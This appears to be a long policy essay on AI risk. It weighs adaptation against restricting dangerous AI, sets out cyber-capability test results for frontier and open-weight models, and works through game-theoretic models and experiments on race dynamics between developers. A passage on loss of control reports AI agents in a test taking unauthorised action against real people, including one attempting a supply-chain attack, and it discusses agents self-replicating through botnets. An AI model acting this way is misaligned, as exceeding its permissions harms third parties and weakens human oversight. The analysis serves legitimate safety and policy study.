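*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It argues that keeping dangerous AI from spreading would require measures that are increasingly extraordinary in all three ways, such as licences for models, a ban on publishing some weights, and perhaps limits on where researchers may travel. It gives the example of the US government, which once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

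Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent for resilience is the *fuzzer*, a program that tests software with huge numbers of inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have been better than people at this for years, and anyone can download one. They helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to the systems being tested. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI, because a fuzzer only finds where a program crashes, and a skilled person then has to turn the crash into an attack. The newest AI models can do that step too. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions caused harm. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while teenagers could take down major websites.

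### What waiting costs

Some of the institutions that most need to adapt would rather wait until the rules are clear. David Mussington, a former official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, argued in 2026 that waiting is riskier than it looks. He gives three reasons in *The deferral trap*, an SC Media article on his white paper of the same name. Attackers adopt AI as soon as it is useful, so defenders who wait fall behind. Staff learn to supervise AI by using it, so an institution that delays adoption doesn't train the people it will need to adopt well. Standards are also being developed now, and organisations that don't take part leave others to write them. He recommends "governed adoption", which requires human judgment before anything consequential happens and lets auditors trace each output to its sources.

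The argument from attackers is sound for a power company that hostile states are already probing. It hardly applies to a hospital's sepsis alarm, because no enemy gains while the hospital waits for better evidence. Mussington's other two reasons apply more widely, but they don't show that an organisation should deploy AI at full scale.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of when a firm should adopt AI, helps to separate these options. Fast progress can make waiting more attractive, because a firm that buys today may be stuck with a system that can't use tomorrow's improvements. Let *k* be the firm's present ability to use AI and *d* the ability it would gain by deploying now. Let *ρ* be the share of future improvement that reaches a system already in place, and *q* the probability that adopting later will be worth the cost. Faster progress then raises the value of waiting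 relative to deploying now if

*kq* > *ρ*(*k* + *d*).

Suppose *k* is 1, *d* is 0.5 and *q* is 90%. Faster progress then favours waiting if the installed system would pick up less than 60% of future improvements. If a small pilot would add 0.3 to the firm's ability, faster progress favours piloting over full deployment whenever that share is below 78%, and possibly above it. The inequality doesn't account for attackers improving in the meantime, so it doesn't refute Mussington. But it suggests that his point about expertise is mostly a reason to run pilots, which train people without tying the organisation to one system.

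A decision to wait may also fail to keep AI out of an organisation. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews with people who work in critical infrastructure, several of whom described planning and regulatory cycles of four or five years. Staff weren't prepared to wait that long and used AI tools that nobody had approved. The organisation has then adopted AI without any governance, which is worse than either waiting or adopting it with governance in place.

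"Governed adoption" carries its own risk, which is that institutions will adopt AI first and leave governance for later. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* warns that institutions under stress can appear to govern AI on paper while lacking the staff and infrastructure to enforce their own rules. These institutions often have the oldest software and the most to fear from attackers. They may have to hire a few competent people first.

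### A model that Anthropic didn't release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less committed to deploying them safely, so it held back the model's release to give defenders time. In this case, withdrawal was a means of adaptation. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*, it also promised $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations.

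The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, confirmed the ability in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-guarded targets.

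By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, not by finding them. Its figures for open-source software support this, since maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Even if they made all 75 repairs in the 45 days after the announcement, patching all 530 would take more than ten months at that pace. The pace may well have improved, since disclosure had only just begun. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

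In the framework's terms, AI had sped up the search for flaws, while defence still depended on people writing and installing patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed to the small number of patches and objected that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its account. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

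That last claim has some support. The security company AISLE took the pieces of code in which Mythos had found its showcase flaws and gave them to smaller models. All eight models it tested, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Results on a second flaw were mixed. But AISLE had told the models where to look, which is much of the work in a program with millions of lines. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that Mythos's real distinction was turning suspected flaws into working attacks at scale, and that in July no model with public weights came close.

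### How long the window lasted

OpenAI took about three weeks to catch up with Anthropic's Mythos. On April 30 AISI published results for GPT-5.5, which solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest set of individual hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, Digital Today reported. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. Anthropic had said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and by July OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, had passed Mythos Preview on a test of writing attacks. OpenAI reserved that model's strongest cyber-defence abilities for approved users, a restriction similar to Anthropic's, so attackers didn't automatically get what OpenAI had.

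For them, the more important date is when a comparable model appears without working safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later put the gap for a newer model, GLM-5.3, at the upper end of the 4-to-7-month range.

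Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write attacks, according to a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026). Moonshot released the model on July 16, exactly 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the company later published them.

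The length of the window therefore depends on which capability is measured. There may never have been a window for recognising a flaw in a short piece of code, while the window for completing the simulated attack at least occasionally was a little over three months. On average, however, Kimi K3 was still well short of Mythos. It completed 17 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6 had in February, five months earlier. When models were tested on writing attacks on the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best closed models took full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

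If open models trailed Mythos by the usual 4 to 7 months, they reached its level between August and early November. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would repeat so large a jump. A reasonable estimate is three to seven months overall, and perhaps longer for writing attacks. Unlike the Glasswing partners, most organisations couldn't use the model themselves and had to rely on the warning and whatever patches arrived.

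It is harder to say how much of this time Anthropic's decision created. Some of it would have existed anyway, because a company that sells a closed model keeps some control over its use. ICIT, the think tank that published Mussington's paper, has argued that the restriction on Mythos was aimed at the wrong target. It divides finding and attacking flaws into four layers, and says people can already cover the first three, or nearly so, with open models. The July results suggest that the remaining layer still mattered. But a defence that depends on open models lacking one ability has to prepare for somebody supplying it.

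### December's test

AISI replaced its old range with harder ones. It spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated research company with strong security controls and no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. GPT-5.6, which had overtaken Mythos in July, never succeeded. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

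The models had no list of known tricks that would get them in. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's main protections, and no security team was watching. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. Unlike most real networks, this one had no cloud services or users. Some of these differences made it easier to attack than a real company's network, but it also lacked the old, neglected systems that most companies have, which made it harder.

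The period before open-weight models match this capability has already begun. GPT-6 Astra existed by late September, when AISI published a different test of it. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, a comparable one would appear between late January and late April 2027. AISI thinks one may appear that year, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with advice to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix flaws within hours instead of days, disconnect old machines that nobody can patch, and rehearse recovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, admitted that none of this was new. He said the tools for defence already exist and only the urgency has changed.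 This is encouraging about the technology, but less so about institutions, which have had the same advice for years.

### Cheap attacks and slow repairs

The owner of a network can run the same model as an attacker, for the same price, and learn where the network is weak. So although a $168 attack is alarming beside a network that took experts five months to build, the comparison isn't quite fair. AISI tested its own systems in a similar way over two weeks. Its staff used frontier models to look for mistakes in the settings of a test copy of its research platform, and they found and fixed several real ones.

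The owner can't get the flaw repaired for $168. Someone has to check that it is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and find a time to install it, perhaps on a machine that runs a hospital ward or a power station. An attacker does none of this and needs only one flaw that the defender missed. If AI makes flaws cheaper for both sides to find but no cheaper to repair, the balance shifts towards attackers even when defenders have the better model.

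Institutions are also slow to prepare. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) records a delay of 445 days for a US law on training government buyers to understand AI. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the February rate, task length would grow almost ninefold in 445 days, so the models buyers learned about would be several generations old by the time they finished their training.

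Kapoor and Narayanan concede most of this. They describe a US government with so many veto points that it struggles to do ordinary things, and they think this is why drastic executive action looks attractive. They reply that restriction doesn't avoid the problem, because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one technical advance makes training much cheaper, a society that invested only in restriction has no other defence. They are right that restriction needs a backup, but the same weak government would have to build it, and they don't explain how that government could become competent within a few months.

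Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She still prefers adaptation because local governments, companies, individuals and many others can contribute to it without waiting for an international agreement. A hospital, for example, can test its backups even if the national legislature is slow to act.

### Harms that leave nobody to adapt

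Adaptation usually improves through failure. Engineers learned from car crashes, and security teams study each intrusion to prevent the next. This doesn't work if the first failure is catastrophic. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone completed one round of the three-step cycle. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some harms are path-dependent, so that even a short period without control does permanent damage. Their example is mass unemployment, which could cause unrest that is harder to manage than the early job losses would have been.

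*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) concludes that where harm would be urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, the priority is to assess a system before deployment and be ready to intervene afterward. The results of the assessment may justify postponing deployment. This allows for restraint in the worst cases, based on the same argument from irreversibility that supports a pause.

Advocates of adaptation answer that a model isn't enough to cause a pandemic, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials now, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. People can put these forms of avoidance, defence and remedy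 in place before the first attack, so they don't always have to learn from disaster. But it is hard to know whether the preparations would work, because nobody can rehearse a pandemic with the real virus in the way a hospital can repeatedly hire friendly hackers to test its network.

The framework fits loss of control less well. Bernardi and colleagues apply it to a gradual version, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to perform better. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes roles until systems have proved trustworthy, requiring human oversight, and giving agencies the power to remove a harmful AI from a position, much as antitrust authorities intervene in companies. These measures can all help while people are still in charge, but the last assumes that people will still be in charge when it is most needed.

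A sudden loss of control is even harder to avoid. Avoidance relies heavily on deterrence, and penalties such as prison don't deter a program. Loss of control can also begin without a malicious user. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents at AISI, an institute that tests dangerous models, took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one of the agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). AISI had to add security to its testing environment afterward.

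Defences against human misuse also offer some protection against an AI agent acting on its own. To copy itself across the internet, an agent has to break into computers, and a patch that keeps out a criminal would keep it out too. The botnet that Amodei fears would therefore spread more slowly if the internet were better maintained. But this helps only while defenders are roughly as capable as the agent. Toner excludes takeover from her argument for this reason. She writes that societies have long experience with people who misuse powerful tools, but none with machines more capable than everyone trying to contain them.

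## Why competition pushes developers to take risks

The second premise of the race objection is that a careful developer's rivals will be less careful. Even developers who understand the danger and would all prefer a safer race can take large risks if cutting back a little on safety improves each one's chance of winning.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these parts:

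- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the others.

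If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When *µ* is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the difference between the best and the worst possible team. When *µ* is 10, it gains only a tenth of that difference.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and there is no disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.82, it wins about two races in three. Its AI causes a disaster in 18% of those wins, yet its expected payoff rises to 0.54, while the other team's falls to 0.34. The other team then has a reason to cut its own safety, and the first has a reason to cut again.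 They stop at a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own.

To find the equilibrium, suppose every team chooses the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, which is the chance that its best rival was ahead by less than *ε*.
2. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. The team therefore gains *εse*/*µ*.
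3. In the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, and

*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

This holds when *µ* is less than *en*, and the chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*). When *µ* is *en* or more, the teams gain too little from cutting corners, so they take every precaution.

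With *µ* and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Each of the five teams still wins one race in five, as it would if they all took full precautions, but its expected payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.04. All five would sign an agreement to take full precautions, but without a way to enforce it, each would have a reason to cheat.

In the formula, enmity matters as much as the number of teams. Halving enmity (*e*) to 0.5 eliminates the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. This is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Having fewer teams also lowers the risk, but the formula assumes the teams are identical, so it doesn't show what happens when an unusually careful one leaves.

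### When teams know who is ahead

The result changes if the teams learn something about capabilities before they choose. Suppose first that each team knows only its own capability, *x*. It then chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. The chance of disaster is

1 − *nµ* / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if *µ* is less than *en* − *e* + 1, and

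(*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) otherwise.

If everyone's capability is public, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Call the leader's advantage Δ. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. It would then expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader takes exactly that much care, again up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is

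1 − *µ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* is less than *e*, and

1 − *µ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) otherwise.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| *µ* and *e* | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| | 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
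| | 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| | 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When two teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 know nothing about capabilities, they take every precaution, but if they can see each other's capabilities, the risk is 42%. The leader is completely safe only if its advantage is at least 1, and in three-quarters of races the advantage is smaller. Races with larger gaps don't offset the risk from these closer ones, because a larger lead can't reduce the risk below zero.

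Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but giving teams more information doesn't always raise the risk. When enmity is low, teams that know only their own capability can be more dangerous than teams that know everybody's. Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk either. When *e* is 0.5, *µ* is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

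In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it fairly realistic to assume that developers don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That assumption is less realistic now that AISI publishes test scores for rival models, such as the nearly equal scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

This doesn't mean that companies should hide their results. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note that each team in the 2013 model chooses only once, so it can't respond to what a rival does. In their own model, two firms each keep advancing until they decide to stop, and the danger depends on how far the leader has gone. Past a certain point, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, one can stop first, expecting its rival to follow. If they find out too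 slowly, both may keep racing until disaster is certain.

Knowing how capable a rival is can be dangerous, but it can be useful to know that the rival has stopped. However, a firm that only partly trusts its rival may treat fast, reliable news of whether it has stopped as a reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

### What the 2013 model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Real teams might have only a vague idea of one another's capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, or be unsure how safe their own systems are. The model also covers only the equilibrium, not the steps towards it.

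The model's other omissions matter more when the teams represent companies. The model has one prize and one moment of danger, and only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Real companies sell many products, and OpenAI's agents did damage though nobody had won anything. In the model, safety always slows teams down, but in practice a reputation for reliability can win customers, particularly cautious ones such as Denver Health. The model also leaves out regulators, courts and employees who might resign. Its teams ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so even the safety level that suits them best as a group may be too low for the public.

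The teams can't respond to each other's restraint by holding back too either, as competitors who meet repeatedly sometimes can. Such cooperation is harder when competitors can't see what the others are doing, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a company's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time, computing power and safety knowledge that builds up over months. In Gan's model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but a lab that speeds up considers only its own share of the extra danger. Economists call the danger it creates for the others an *externality*. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it.

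In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule held the labs to the pace that was best for them as a group, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%.

Gan then asks how much of the hurry comes from each cause. At racing speed, another month's delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A lab that was merely impatient and indifferent to its rivals' losses would accept the delay for any reduction above 0.0075, so the prize for finishing first has to explain the rest of the hurry. If that is right, making labs pay for the danger they impose on others would do less than making it matter less who finishes first.

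These numbers are largely assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the pull of the prize at whatever strength would make labs race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to produce such a race, but it isn't evidence that the real prize is that strong. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the prize explains less of the difference between racing and coordinating, though still a large part.

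### People playing the race for money

A model assumes that people follow their incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this assumption by paying people to play an online race game and analysed the choices of 338 participants. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which advanced their company one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

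An unsafe move also immediately earned more points than a safe one. It earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe move. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

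The rules imply the following expected earnings, in points, for a race of nine rounds, the average length:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At 60% and 90%, this is a race condition. A player can turn a tie into a win with a single unsafe move at little risk, but if both players always move unsafely, both do badly. At 10%, there is hardly a dilemma, because two players who always move unsafely earn slightly more than two who never do.

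Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict how people played. Instead, participants moved unsafely 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choices in the gamble did not predict how they played.

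The researchers added the 10% group later, after people didn't behave as the original theory predicted. That group made unsafe moves 64% of the time. The difference is weak evidence that risk matters, since 69% of that group's members came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

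The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis that the researchers designed after their predictions had failed. Participants were more likely to move unsafely if their rival had just done so. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move. The pattern held in all the main regressions that included the rival's previous move. But two players in a pair share a history, and some pairs may be more prone to unsafe moves than others. In a different regression that allows for this, the estimate was less than half as large as in the fullest main regression and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

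The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind seemed more willing to take risks when both players had just moved safely, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048, versus *p* = 0.113 in the other). When a player had just made an unsafe move, being behind tended to go with less risk-taking.

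### From players to companies

The experiment's results apply only partly to companies. The players were anonymous strangers who couldn't talk, the study took about 20 minutes, and the prize was £2. Individuals making quick decisions are a poor substitute for companies with boards, engineers, lawyers and investors. A setback also hurt only the player who had it, whereas the catastrophes in the race models hurt everyone. People might be more careful when other people's lives are at stake rather than £2, or less careful because others would bear most of the loss.

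The habit of matching a rival might carry over from the experiment to companies. Players could see each other's last move, and those whose rival had played safe were more inclined to play safe themselves. A company usually sees a rival's release date but not the tests it skipped, so it may match the rival's speed without knowing what precautions the rival took. It may also wrongly assume that the rival cut corners, and do the same in response. The experiment can't show how often companies do this, but it gives some reason to think that credible news of a rival's caution would encourage other companies to be careful.

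Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for the human players. Most of the models used only a few patterns of play, while people used all eleven that the researchers identified.

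Their results are weak evidence of how a race affects the people running AI companies. Telling a model that it was a risk-taker instead of risk-averse raised its unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. When the researchers checked whether a different, smaller model could follow the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. In races with three, four and five players, unsafe play by two OpenAI models didn't rise steadily with the number of competitors, although the no-information version of the 2013 model predicts that it would. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of more competitors.

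### How experts rank the pressure

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

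Competition scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, sharing the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments carried on as before. Their estimate fell to 7% with practical, cost-effective countermeasures, one of the largest drops for any risk.

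Only experts who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, and 68 of the 272 did so for competition. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competition didn't make the top five. Those who study the race may know something the others don't, or they may study it because it already worried them. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel had no record of accurate forecasting and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

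The ranking is also hard to interpret because competition mostly does harm through other risks on the list. A company in a hurry might release a model that helps someone build a weapon, and an expert could count the resulting deaths under either heading. The 16.6% therefore can't be added to the other figures. It also isn't independent support for the race models, since specialists in AI risk are likely to know them, and Saeri and colleagues cite the 2013 paper when they explain why a developer that slows down is the only one to lose by it.

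The experts' written comments help explain why they thought countermeasures would work. One expected companies to release models even when they knew that serious harm was probable, as car and chemical firms had done with their products. Another thought developers could reduce the competitive pressure fairly easily, because none of them wants an accident that turns the public against the whole industry. They could set up a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police one another and set minimum safety standards. The same expert was less certain that anything similar would work between countries.

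## What changes when one actor withdraws

The race objection holds only if the race is at least as dangerous after a competitor leaves as it was before. In the simplest race model, by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster falls from 67% with three identical teams to 50% with two, if *µ* and *e* are 1 and nobody knows any team's capability. Each remaining team is more likely to win without cutting corners, so it has more to lose by cutting them.

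Some settings of the model do make a departure harmful. If *µ* is 4, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from three teams to two raises the risk from 3.1% to 4.7%, because a weak and reckless team then has only one rival that might beat it. But people usually make the race objection for a different reason, which is that they think the company that leaves is more careful than the ones that stay.

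### When the careful one leaves

Suppose three companies are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI. One of them would run a 10% risk of disaster and the other two would run 30% each, so the overall risk is the average, 23.3%. If the careful company leaves and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 30%, so the race objection is right in that case.

But the departure might also calm the race. If the remaining companies take more care and their risk falls below 23.3%, leaving was the better choice. More generally, let *w* be the careful company's chance of winning, *a* its risk and *b* the risk of each rival. Leaving helps if it lowers the rivals' risk by more than

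*w*(*b* − *a*).

With the same risks of 10% and 30%, a company that has a 10% chance of winning should leave if its rivals' risk would then drop below 28%. A company with a 50% chance should leave only if their risk would drop below 20%. The objection is therefore strongest for a company that is both likely to win and much safer than its rivals, and it fails if the company only claims to be safer.

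It is hard to be both, since precautions usually take time. Armstrong and colleagues have every team choose its safety level in the same way, but their model can also accommodate a team that takes every precaution whatever the others do. Give it two ordinary rivals with a safety level of *s*, and keep *µ* and *e* at 1:

1. The careful team wins only if it is more capable than both rivals by more than 1 − *s*. The chance of this is *s*³/3.
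2. The rivals split the remaining races, so each wins with probability 1/2 − *s*³/6.
3. A rival that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*, which is worth *εs*. This costs it *ε* times the chance that it would have won anyway.
4. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *s* = 1/2 − *s*³/6, which makes *s* about 0.48.

The careful team wins fewer than 4% of races. The chance of disaster is 67% if all three teams cut corners, 50% if the careful team leaves, and 49.9% if it stays. Staying in the race therefore adds almost nothing to the good the team does by refusing to cut corners. A team would have to be much more capable than its rivals to win a third of the races while taking almost every precaution.

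This calculation leaves out the good influence a careful company can have on its rivals, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Suppose the two rivals in the first example would run a 40% risk without that influence. If they returned to that level after the careful company left, the overall risk would rise from 23.3% to 40%.

Amodei also concedes that a careful leader speeds up the field. If rivals run a 30% risk because they are hurrying to keep up with the leader, and would otherwise run 20%, the leader's presence does more harm than good. He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices are some evidence that Anthropic is more careful than a purely commercial company. They don't show whether its care lowers risk more than its pressure on rivals raises it, because nobody can observe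 the industry without Anthropic.

The timing of a company's withdrawal also matters. A company that never enters the race doesn't speed it up. If a company leaves after years at the front, its rivals keep what they have learned from it, so leaving may end its good influence without undoing the acceleration.

### A race for a prize

Gan's model, published in November 2026, tests withdrawal more directly because the other labs can respond when one slows down. In this model, a capable AI system is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and each step towards a stronger system adds more danger. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger. A slower lab has more of this knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range, which labs at full speed cross in about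 three months.

A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the commercial prize by 2.5. With a year's lead over two level rivals, a lab has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

Let *N* be the number of labs and *r* the monthly rate at which they discount the future. Let *κ* measure how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and let *π* be the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

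*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

A cumulative hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−*H*). The first term contains *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is what a lab gains by taking chances of winning from its *N* − 1 rivals. With three labs, *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083.

If a common rule moved all the labs together, none would gain on the others, and they would accept any delay that reduced the hazard by at least *r*, a threshold about 33 times lower. They would therefore take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6% instead of 75%, or 4% if they also spent a quarter of their computing power on safety instead of a twentieth.

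At first, each of the three labs spends 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable. Gan then holds one lab to a slower pace and lets the other two respond.

| Share spent by the lab that holds back | Share its rivals then spend | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
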